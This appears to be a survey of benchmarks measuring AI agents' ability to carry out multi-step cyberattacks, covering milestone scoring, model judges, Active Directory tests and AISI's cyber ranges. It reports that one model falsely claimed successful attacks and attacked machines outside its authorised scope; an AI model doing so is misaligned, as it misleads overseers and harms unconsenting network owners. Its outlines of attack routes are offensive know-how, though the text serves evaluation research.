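AI agents that succeeded on separate tasks did not at first do as well on longer attacks. Hack The Box, which sells security training and testing, ran a contest between AI and human teams in April 2025. AI teams did about as well as the 403 human teams on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* reports these results from a product announcement by Hack The Box, which has an interest in showing that AI agents need more testing.

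Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026 on a single challenge that required agents to combine several vulnerabilities. Agents completed the chain in only 17% of attempts. In most attempts, they failed to find all the vulnerabilities or could not make them work together.

The Hack The Box result no longer describes the best models. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in six of ten attempts. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a much better-defended network in every completed run.

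A gap between performance on separate tasks and on cyber ranges may remain for other models. On AISI's separate tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also cannot tell from where GLM-5.2 stalled whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long attack.

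## 2024 to 2026: partial credit for unfinished attacks

A pass-or-fail score gives every failed attack a zero, so it doesn't show where each attack stopped. Peng and colleagues stress that a system failing at the first step of reconnaissance has fundamentally different abilities from one failing at the last step of exploitation.

Suppose the designers of the office network choose five milestones:

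1. identify the flawed program on the web server;
2. run commands on the web server;
3. become its administrator;
4. log in to the accountant's workstation;
5. read the payroll file.

Two agents each make ten attempts, and neither reads the file, so both have a success rate of 0%. The first agent always stops after milestone 1, for an average of 20% of the milestones. The second always gets as far as the workstation, for an average of 80%, so the company has more reason to worry about it.

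An average can also hide differences between agents. An agent that always stops after milestone 2 averages 40%, and so does one that reaches no milestones in five attempts and gets to the workstation in the other five. The first probably can't escalate its privileges, while the second can do most of the attack but often fails to get started. To tell them apart, evaluators need to report how many attempts reached each milestone.

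### Subtasks, milestones and stages

PentestGPT's designers used partial credit early on. For the original evaluation, they divided 13 practice machines into 182 subtasks (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026, *Big Enough to Break Out*). According to He and colleagues, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more subtasks than GPT-4 did on its own.

Cybench's subtasks are guiding questions that people wrote in advance. Each question has a known answer, so nobody has to interpret the agent's commands to judge its progress, but the questions also help the agent.

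AutoPenBench measures how far an attempt got before it failed. It tracks progress with command milestones for individual commands and stage milestones for the larger phases of the attack, then calculates a progress rate between 0 and 1. An agent that reached six of ten equally weighted milestones would have a progress rate of 0.6. CHECKMATE, a system that combines a language model with a classical planner, has a similar list of 11 milestones covering the usual course of a penetration test.

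PentestEval instead tests each stage separately, with 346 tasks drawn from 12 scenarios. If an agent fails to find a weakness, the evaluators can still give it a known weakness and test whether it can write an exploit. With milestones, the failed search would have ended the attempt, and the agent's ability to write exploits would remain unknown. PentestEval reports a mean score of 0.41, with the lowest results in deciding how to attack and in writing exploits. This score is harder to interpret than a progress rate because different stages use different measures, and it doesn't mean that an agent would get 41% of the way through an attack.

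Giving an agent the result of an earlier stage can greatly increase its success rate. On Fang and colleagues' 15 known vulnerabilities, GPT-4 succeeded 87% of the time with a description of the vulnerability and 7% without one. CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of 920 tasks by He and colleagues, asks agents to find a vulnerability, prove that it is real and write a fix. Agents completed 7.6% of the full tasks, compared with 82.3% when they only had to write the fix. The researchers conclude that finding the vulnerability is the main obstacle.

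### Taking milestones from published solutions

Someone has to write the milestones and decide which ones each attempt reached. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) reduced this work in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* by starting from published solutions. Their benchmark, DeepRed, consists of ten practice machines, and they turned the public write-up for each machine into a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights.

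Language models then score the attempt in two stages. A summary model condenses the log, which is often too long to judge directly. A judge model reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as passed or failed based on the result, regardless of which tool the agent used. The score is the number of checkpoints passed. The summary also includes the thoughts and plans that the agent writes down every five steps. These help explain the agent's actions, but they also expose the judge to the agent's own account of its progress.

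To check the scoring, four people labelled 60 logs, with two people assigned to each log. The first logs took several hours each, and later ones took less than an hour. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of checkpoints on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because agents fail most checkpoints. If a person marks 20% of checkpoints as passed, a judge that marks every checkpoint as failed will still agree with the person 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80%, so the judge's kappa is 0. If the judge also marks 20% as passed and agrees with the person on 90% of checkpoints, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

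Pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.78. The table shows the average agreement between the human raters and each combination of models.

| Summary model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by Grok 4.1 Fast | Judged by GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

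With summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, all four judges agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Al-Kaswan and colleagues think weak summaries can remove or distort the evidence before it reaches the judge, so reliable grading depends on the summaries as well as the judge model.

The best combination reached 0.72, close to the human raters. Because it was the best of 12 tested on the same 60 logs, it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The logs came from only three agents, two of which were among the ten in the main results, so the judges' accuracy on the other eight is less certain.

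### Other ways to judge progress

Lovelace and colleagues had people score the transcripts against a 14-step checklist for each of two practice machines. The researchers wrote each checklist from at least two independent walkthroughs before reading any transcripts. An agent earned credit only if the transcript contained direct evidence of the result, such as the output of a command. The agent's claim to have succeeded did not count. No second person independently scored the transcripts, and the researchers say that adding this check would strengthen future work.

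In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge attacks that moved through a Windows network. In each run, the same model was both agent and judge. This avoids mixing models within a run, but it also means that different agents had different judges. A model that misreads its results while attacking might misread them again while judging.

The researchers compared every verdict with the logs, but only for runs in which the agent followed an expert's plan. They warn that the judges sometimes rejected good evidence or accepted weak evidence.

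*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which much of the scoring can be automatic. The software generates a new password or configuration value for each version of a task, and an agent passes the corresponding checkpoint only if that exact value appears in output that the agent could read. This removes most of the need for interpretation, but the designers have to build the network around values that a program can recognise.

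### Where the attempts stopped

In early trials of DeepRed, no agent got the final flag on any of the ten machines, so a pass-or-fail score would have given them all zero. Partial credit revealed differences between models in the main experiment, which ran each of ten models three times on every machine. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, four other models completed 20% to 22%, and the weakest completed 5%.

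Attempts could last up to 60 steps, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 and then tended to get lost. Some gained ordinary user access and searched for the flag without trying to become administrator. Others kept repeating commands that had failed, or started over. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used about 32 million per attempt, while MiMo-V2 Flash used 58 million and completed 20% of the checkpoints.

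These scores do not represent the best agents of 2026, because the researchers excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Lovelace and colleagues tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a new autonomous version of PentestGPT. It completed all 14 steps in every valid run on both machines that had checklists.

They also tested the older version of PentestGPT, in which a person runs the commands, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It failed on both machines, but it completed 7 of 14 steps on one and, in two attempts on the other, 9 and 7 steps. The two systems differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the models. Public walkthroughs exist for both machines, so either model might have reproduced parts of a solution from its training data.

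The reasons for the failures are clearer from the transcripts than from the step counts. In all three failed attempts, the agent became fixated on an approach that was not working. In the attempt that reached 9 steps, it found a file whose name was the password, but it mistook the file's contents for the password and spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In one of the attempts that reached 7 steps, the agent repeated earlier analysis as if it had forgotten it, and later misunderstood the purpose of a number it had found. Both of these attempts were on the same machine, and the two-step difference in their scores shows little of how differently they failed.

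### Retrying and moving on too early

Mamun and colleagues tested AI models on two attacks. The first had nine tasks, and the second had ten and required more movement between machines. With an expert's plan to follow, three of five models completed all nine tasks of the first attack. Gemini 3 Pro stopped after three, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale after one. In the second attack, none of the four models completed more than six tasks. The published results are the best of several runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

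Agents mostly failed at keeping a working connection to the right machine, or at obtaining passwords and using them to gain another account's rights. In the office intrusion, an agent with these problems would fail somewhere between the web server and the workstation.

Agents could also waste a lot of effort, even on tasks they completed. One agent needed nine attempts to set up a single connection, which took 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Another failed all 15 times it tried to obtain an administrator's credentials. It used about 260,000 tokens on those attempts, roughly a fifth of the run's total.

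Some agents had the opposite problem and moved on before they had what they needed. In one run, the judge had marked the search for credentials as unfinished, but the agent continued as if it had administrator rights. It tried an old password on a new machine, which did not work, and the attack ended short of its objective. Mamun and colleagues describe individual cases of retrying and of moving on too early but do not report how often either happened across all runs.

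### Did the agent reach the skill being tested?

Shao and colleagues argue that a failed attempt may provide no evidence about the skill a task is meant to test. Their main task is meant to test whether an agent can retain information during a long attack. The agent must find a generated value, complete 2 to 20 other actions, and then use the value.

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts, which looks like a memory problem. But it found the value in only 6 attempts, and 5 of those succeeded. The overall success rate is the product of two others:

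5/15 = 6/15 (found the value) × 5/6 (succeeded after finding it)

Nine of the ten failures therefore happened before the agent had anything to remember.

The logs suggested a reason. In several failed attempts, the agent kept trying to log in through a remote-access service when it should have been exploring the web services. The researchers tested this explanation with matched pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent received a message that explained which services were which. In the other, it received a message of the same length with no useful information.

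In 87 valid pairs, the useful message raised the share of attempts that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%. This is much stronger evidence than the logs alone, because the paired runs differed only in the message.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the useful message had the opposite effect. It lowered the share of attempts that found the value from 98.9% to 79.1%. Across all conditions, the newer model finished only 36% of the attempts in which it found the value, compared with 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment did not show why, but the results suggest that evaluators should not assume a newer model will get stuck in the same place as an older one.

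### Why pass-or-fail scoring persists

He and colleagues reviewed 19 benchmarks and found that most still use pass-or-fail completion as their main measure. Their exceptions include AutoPenBench and CVE-Bench, which give partial credit for milestones, and PentestEval, which scores individual stages. Partial credit has several weaknesses that may help explain why it is not more common.

One problem, raised by Happe and Cito, is that a list of milestones usually assumes a single route. In one of Mamun and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan of 20 tasks and completed 19 of them. It failed only to obtain the administrator's credentials, which the rest of the attack was supposed to depend on, but it found another way in and read the target file. Under a strict checklist, this successful attack would have counted as incomplete.

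Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest writing a separate list for each route, although they report that each of their ten machines had only one. Lovelace and colleagues gave credit for any valid route. Both solutions require someone to recognise an unexpected route as valid. Lovelace and colleagues had no checklist for a third machine, Metasploitable 2, because it has many independent weaknesses and no single intended attack. For the same reason, a range without a planted route cannot have fixed milestones.

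Another problem is that DeepRed's score and AISI's average number of steps completed on its corporate range give every checkpoint or step equal weight. In the office network, identifying the program on the web server might take one command, while getting from there to the workstation might take hours, yet each would count as one milestone. Publishing the share of attempts that reached each milestone is simpler than weighting milestones by difficulty, which would require designers to guess what agents find hard. If 90% of attempts reach one milestone and only 10% reach the next, readers can see where the hard part is.

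Scores from different milestone lists are also difficult to compare. An agent that becomes administrator of the web server has reached three of the five office milestones, or 60%. If the designers had split the first milestone into three, the same attempt would score five out of seven, or 71%. Mamun and colleagues' results have this problem when agents write their own plans. In the first attack, those plans had between 9 and 20 tasks, so 50% could mean very different amounts of progress. Comparisons are safer when every agent has the same target and the same list.

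Reliable scoring takes expert time, even with model judges, because people have to understand each target well enough to write its checkpoints and then check a sample of the verdicts. After that, scoring is much faster and cheaper, though not as fast or cheap as checking a flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues estimate that running their ten models on all ten machines costs about $70, and their judge takes a few minutes per log.

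A more basic objection is that an attack that nearly reaches its objective may do little of the harm of one that succeeds. If nobody reads the payroll file, the payroll records are still private, and a score of 80% may exaggerate the danger. This is a good reason to report the final result separately. But an intruder who controls the web server and has the accountant's password has already done some damage, and a person could take over from there. Lovelace and colleagues also argue that defenders can use partial scores to track agents' progress before complete attacks become common.

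The warning is useful only if progress on early milestones predicts success on later ones, and it may not. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, among attempts that received the uninformative message, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found the value more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (99% of the time versus 66%) but finished the task less often (44% versus 64%).

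## 2025 to 2026: attacks across networks of several machines

An attack on a single machine ends when the agent controls it, but on a network, controlling one machine is often useful mainly for what the agent finds there, such as a password that works on another machine.

In the office intrusion, the agent had few places to try the accountant's password. In a larger office with 30 machines, an agent that had collected 10 passwords would have 300 combinations of password and machine to consider, before counting the different accounts on each machine. Trying them all is risky, because many networks lock an account after a few wrong guesses. The agent needs a record of where it found each password, whose it is and where it has already tried it.

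An agent on a network must also choose among routes. While it is trying to crack one password, it may have five other leads, and it has to decide when to give up on the password. Some opportunities appear only when somebody else acts, for example when an employee logs in to a shared server, so the agent may need to come back later.

### Cochise on the Game of Active Directory

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested these abilities on the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. It groups them into domains, and servers called domain controllers check the logins. GOAD has three domains, five Windows servers and 30 user accounts, and software imitates ordinary users' activity in the background.

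The test assumed a breach, so the agent started on a Linux machine inside the network. It had a list of likely usernames and a standard list of common passwords, but no working login. Its instructions were to take over as many accounts as possible and, ultimately, an administrator's account that controls a whole domain.

Happe and Cito's agent, cochise, has two parts, a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a written tree of tasks and findings, chooses the next task, and passes it to the executor with the information needed to do it. The executor writes and runs commands for up to ten rounds, reports back, and then loses its history, so the tree is cochise's only lasting record of the network.

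This design keeps old command output from filling the model's memory and lets a user resume a test from a saved tree. But the executor receives only the information the planner passes on. The planner's instructions to crack a password hash sometimes omitted the hash or contained a placeholder instead. The executor then failed even though cochise had already found the hash.

The researchers compared five configurations and ran each one six times for two hours. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had no built-in reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen3 were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The fifth configuration used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor.

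The combination of o1 and GPT-4o compromised an average of 1.83 accounts per run and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.83, compared with 0.33 for models without built-in reasoning. Over six runs, o1 and GPT-4o compromised 11 accounts in total and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5, but the 11 included only five different accounts out of 30. The two stronger configurations also went through 80% more planning rounds, so part of their lead may come from attempting more tasks.

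### What an account cost

A run with o1 and GPT-4o cost $23.28 on average, and the planner accounted for about 94% of that. Happe and Cito report a cost of $17.56 per compromised account. They average the six runs' separate costs per account, so a run that compromised one account counts as much as a run that compromised three. Dividing the total cost by all 11 accounts gives about $12.70.

The strongest configuration was probably not the cheapest per account. A copy of cochise's project page on Ecosyste.ms lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at around $2 an hour, or $4 a run. At 0.83 compromised accounts per run, each account would cost about $5. DeepSeek-V3 cost 26 cents a run but compromised few accounts.

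Happe and Cito consider these costs competitive with those of human testers, whose firms typically charge $100 to $300 an hour. But the study didn't have human testers attack GOAD, so it doesn't show how many accounts they would have compromised per hour. Clients also pay testers to explain the weaknesses and judge which ones matter.

### Near misses and dead ends

Professional penetration testers reviewed the logs and counted an account as compromised only if the agent obtained a readable password or successfully used a stolen hash or login ticket. They also recorded leads the agent noted but did not follow, and "almost-there" attacks, which would have worked with a small change. A fixed list of milestones would not have suited GOAD, because it has more attack routes than its published maps show.

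Several near misses involved keeping track of details across the network. Agents directed an attack at a real domain but sent it to another domain's server. They tried to crack a crackable hash but had copied it in the wrong format. They also read a file that hinted at a password but did not connect the hint with any user. Whenever o1 and GPT-4o analysed a script that contained a plain-text password, they found it.

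o1 and GPT-4o produced invalid commands 35.9% of the time, although cochise often repaired them using the error message. Agents also fixated on one approach for five or more tasks in a row while other leads were available. The runs with o1 ended with an average of 6.5 leads unexplored, so a longer time limit might have led to more compromised accounts.

Qwen3 had more basic problems. It could not work new results into the task tree, and it regularly reported successful attacks that had not happened. It also attacked machines that were off limits under its instructions, and on a client's network those attacks would be unauthorised.

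### Repeating the experiment

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a replication report with the same title as the original paper, provides the code, the logs and instructions for rebuilding the test. It includes no new runs, and no independent team took part, so it makes the results easier to check but does not confirm them.

Other researchers can use the logs to recount the compromised accounts without setting up GOAD. Happe and Cito repeated each configuration until two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads. The slowest configuration needed six runs to reach that point, so they ran all five six times.

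Two runs that find nothing new are weak evidence that an agent has nothing left to find. If each further run had a 30% chance of finding something new, two in a row would still find nothing new 49% of the time. Six runs are enough to show a large difference between models, but the averages are still imprecise.

GOAD takes two to three hours to install, and researchers should rebuild it after every run because the attacks alter the machines. Its developers keep adding weaknesses, so the report names the exact version Happe and Cito used. They had to leave out one of the programs that GOAD installs because Microsoft had stopped offering it. Anyone who repeats the experiment may have to make similar changes, even with the same version.

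Happe has since reported much better results in *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a series of posts for Netidee, the programme that funds his research. He writes that a recent version of cochise with Gemini 3 Flash reliably takes control of one or two of GOAD's three domains for less than two euros, but he does not say how many runs this is based on. Both cochise and the model had changed since 2025, so either or both could explain the improvement.

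### What finishing a public network proves

Horizon3, which sells automated penetration testing, claims that its purpose-built product solved GOAD in 14 minutes. This figure is hard to compare with the cochise results, which count the accounts taken in two hours rather than the time needed to finish.

GOAD's configuration file, which lists its accounts and weaknesses, is public, and so are walkthroughs. A company can run its product on GOAD as often as it likes and improve whatever fails. Fast, well-tested versions of the attacks that work there would be enough for the product to benefit, even if it stored none of GOAD's passwords.

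GOAD is a standard training network for penetration testers. Finishing it quickly is still useful evidence, because a client would want a product to find the weaknesses it contains. But it does not show how the product would do on a network whose weaknesses the product's developers have never seen.

Language models' training data may also have included material about GOAD. Happe and Cito searched the original logs for signs of this, such as an agent using a password it could not yet have discovered, and found none. The models did guess passwords based on the *Game of Thrones* theme. Real testers also base guesses on what they know about an organisation, but a famous television series makes the guessing easier. The search covered only the 2025 models, so newer ones may still have been trained on material about GOAD.

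A stronger test would change the passwords, the account names and the location of each weakness before every run, much as Becker and colleagues rearranged the hosts in their simulator. It would still test only familiar kinds of weakness in new places.

### Incalmo: choosing actions instead of writing commands

More than a third of cochise's commands were invalid, and one possible remedy is to stop asking the model to write them. Incalmo, built by Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, takes this approach. The model chooses a high-level action, such as scanning the network, and separate expert agents turn it into commands. In the office intrusion, the model could decide to search the web server for passwords without writing the search commands itself.

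Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo in MHBench, a set of ten environments with several machines each. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reports that models with Incalmo at least partly succeeded in nine environments and completed the whole attack in five. The completed attacks included copying data from dozens of databases and entering separated parts of a network.

Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2 Flash completed five environments with Incalmo, while larger models without it failed entirely. The comparison changes both the model and the software around it, but the larger models should have had the advantage if anything, so Incalmo must have more than made up for the difference in size.

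Incalmo also does some of the work that cochise left to the model. Its designers decided in advance which actions an attacker might need, much as a simulator's designers do, although Incalmo's actions run on real machines. Listing suitable actions also gives the model a hint about how to attack the network. The results show that the models could combine those actions into an attack, but not whether they could have succeeded on a network that required an action missing from the list.

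### CHECKMATE: a planner that learns facts as it goes

CHECKMATE, described in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, leaves even less of the planning to the model. It uses preconditions and effects, as the earlier PDDL planners did, but it can start with little more than an address because an action's effect can remain unknown until the action is carried out.

The system repeats four steps:

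1. The planner works out which predefined actions are possible, given the facts established so far.
2. A language model chooses one of them.
3. A language-model agent carries it out on the real target.
4. Fixed rules or a language model turn the output into new facts.

In the office, the first action might be a scan of the web server. If it identifies a web application, the planner records that as a fact, which makes new actions possible, such as checking the application's version or trying an exploit for it. If the known facts are ever enough for a complete plan, CHECKMATE follows it to the goal.

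When CHECKMATE runs out of actions, it reports that the target cannot be solved. That conclusion is less reliable than Metric-FF's "no plan", because a language model might have misread some output and left out a fact needed to find an attack path.

The researchers compared CHECKMATE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 120 targets, each built around a vulnerable application. CHECKMATE gained interactive access to the target in 88% of its attempts, and the researchers report an improvement of more than 20% over Claude Code's success rate.

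On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CHECKMATE took an average of 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. In repeated tests, CHECKMATE succeeded on all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. If Claude Code had the same chance of success on every task, that result would correspond to a success rate of about 91% per attempt.

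On one target, CHECKMATE needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code gave up on a scan that needed only the right permissions to work, wrote its own replacement, and kept switching between possible attacks. But the step counts exaggerate the gap, because one of CHECKMATE's predefined actions can include a thorough scan that Claude Code would perform in several commands.

The targets gave CHECKMATE little opportunity to move between machines, although lateral movement is one of its 11 milestones. Its record of facts should help an agent track which password belongs to which machine, but the experiment doesn't test this. The planner would also have many more possible actions to consider on a large network.

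### CAIBench's ranges

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, combined existing puzzles and knowledge tests with ten exercises that they call cyber ranges. Judging by their descriptions, most of these exercises are single practice machines rather than networks of several machines. The exercises cover skills such as web exploitation, password guessing and privilege escalation, but lateral movement is not among the skills listed for any of them.

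The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops two of the models they tested, alias0 and alias1. The table compares success rates on the ranges with those on two sets of separate puzzles.

| Model | Basic puzzles | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |

Scores on separate puzzles did not reliably predict scores on the ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both sets of puzzles, but GPT-5 did best on the ranges. The two Alias models tied on the basic puzzles but were 20 percentage points apart on the ranges. However, the model that scored lowest of the four on Cybench also scored lowest on the ranges.

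If each range counts equally, these differences amount to one range, with GPT-5 solving six and alias1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving five each. One more success would have changed the order, so the scores cannot establish which of the three is better at this kind of exercise.

Knowledge tests were an even poorer guide to performance on the ranges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on security, and all five models with published scores got between 70% and 78%. Alias0 scored highest on these questions and lowest on the ranges. The researchers conclude that knowing about cybersecurity does not mean a model can carry out an attack, and these results support that even for single machines.

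### Model or scaffold?

Cochise, Incalmo and CHECKMATE all place software between the model and the target, so their scores depend on both the model and the software. The CHECKMATE paper tested how much each part mattered by replacing one at a time. The first test ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another agent, OpenInterpreter, instead of Claude Code, and the second ran Claude Code with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini instead of Sonnet.

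Neither new combination of model and scaffold confirmed a specific exploitable weakness on any task, whereas the original combination regularly did so and went on to gain access. The original model and scaffold depended on each other, so the performance cannot be credited to either one alone or divided between them. For example, if the original pair solved 80% of tasks and replacing either part lowered the score to zero, adding the two losses would give 160 percentage points, twice the original score.

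The replacements were not neutral either, because Anthropic develops both Claude Code and Sonnet, and OpenInterpreter may have suited Sonnet less well for reasons unrelated to penetration testing. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also found that the match between model and scaffold made a difference of up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own.

A fairer test would run at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, on the same networks and with the same budget. Researchers could then measure how much the choice of model matters within a given scaffold, and how much the choice of scaffold matters for a given model. If a scaffold helped one model much more than the other, they would also know that its benefit might not carry over to the next model.

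That possibility matters because models are improving quickly. In an earlier post for Netidee, Happe notes that software developers are moving from specialised tools to models that run ordinary commands themselves, and asks whether the abstraction layers in systems such as Incalmo will become unnecessary. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such layers may be unnecessary for separate tasks, since two coding agents with minimal instructions did better than most specialised frameworks. Attacking a network requires more memory and planning, so a scaffold could remain useful there for longer.

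Which combination of model and scaffold to test also depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a product should test the exact model and scaffold it will buy. Someone assessing how much damage a model could do should try several good scaffolds and focus on the best result, since an attacker can choose the one that works.

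## Spring and summer 2026: cyber ranges completed from start to finish

In March 2026, AISI published tests of seven language models on two cyber ranges it had built, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. No model finished either range. By mid-May, one model had finished both, and by mid-August, an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, had finished The Last Ones.

### Two ranges with planted routes

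The Last Ones imitates a corporate network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a route that includes reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI divided the route into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, an average of a little under 40 minutes per step.

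Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical equipment. The attack on it has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Both ranges have a planted route, a chain of weaknesses that the designers put there on purpose, so there is always a way through the network. In the office example, the designers would have left the accountant's password in a file for the agent to find and reuse. An agent can still fail by missing a clue.

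Each run allowed up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaced older parts of the record with summaries that the model wrote. As with cochise's task tree, the agent could lose track of a password if the summary left it out. The evaluators told the agent whether it had completed the attack, but McFadyen and colleagues note that it received no signals about partial progress.

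From these runs, AISI reports both the number of full completions and the average number of steps completed.

### Results from April to August

AISI reported the first completions in April, when Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, finished none of its 10 runs.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development. In May, AISI reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a large jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

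Published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original result as 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. The tests may have used different versions of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* labels the one in the May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". A difference of one run in ten is too small to matter much.

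Some of the July figures come from a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their assessment also gives results for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and for the strongest US models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, is dated 24 July. According to *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, the card includes AISI's finding that Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 runs, about as well as Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5.

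The table covers The Last Ones only. AISI did not publish the intervals, which follow from the counts by a standard formula.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Runs completed | 95% interval for the completion rate | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
| April | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | – |
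| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | – |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | – |
| July | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 11 |
| July, updated August | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 17 |
| July, updated August | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% | 28.5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | – |

Between the end of July and 26 October, AISI's blog listed no further post about results from these two ranges.

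### How much ten runs can establish

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model would finish. If a model finishes 3 of 10 runs, the 95% exact confidence interval for its true completion rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten runs only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

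Several of the differences in the table could therefore be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, their nine completions of The Last Ones across 20 runs would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. These counts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. It probably is better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the older version had failed to finish.

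The evidence for a difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 is much stronger. If the two models were equally capable, a split as uneven as 0 and 8 would happen less than once in a thousand such comparisons. But Opus 4.6's score of zero doesn't prove that it could never finish, because a model with a 10% chance of finishing each run would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

These calculations assume the runs are independent and account only for chance variation between runs on one network. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show how the model would perform on a different network. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times but could not finish Cooling Tower.

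AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure doesn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Shao and colleagues found the same problem in their memory test, where most failed attempts ended before the agent had anything to remember.

### Where the unfinished runs stopped

Mythos Preview's ten runs in April completed about 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of those, so the seven unfinished runs completed about 124 steps, or an average of about 17.7 each.

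The earlier p^n formula provides a comparison. If 32 equal and independent steps gave a completion rate of 30%, each step would succeed 96.3% of the time, and the average run would complete about 18 steps. The unfinished runs would average only about 12. The same calculation is possible for the other results that include both scores:

| Model | Runs completed | Average steps, all runs | Formula's average, all runs | Average steps, unfinished runs | Formula's average, unfinished runs |
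|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 9.8 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| Most capable US models | 13 of 20 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 22.0 | 14.3 |

The last row assumes that CAISI's average of 28.5 steps comes from the two models that finished 6 and 7 runs. This is a rough calculation from 40 runs, and neither institute published it. For Mythos Preview alone, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

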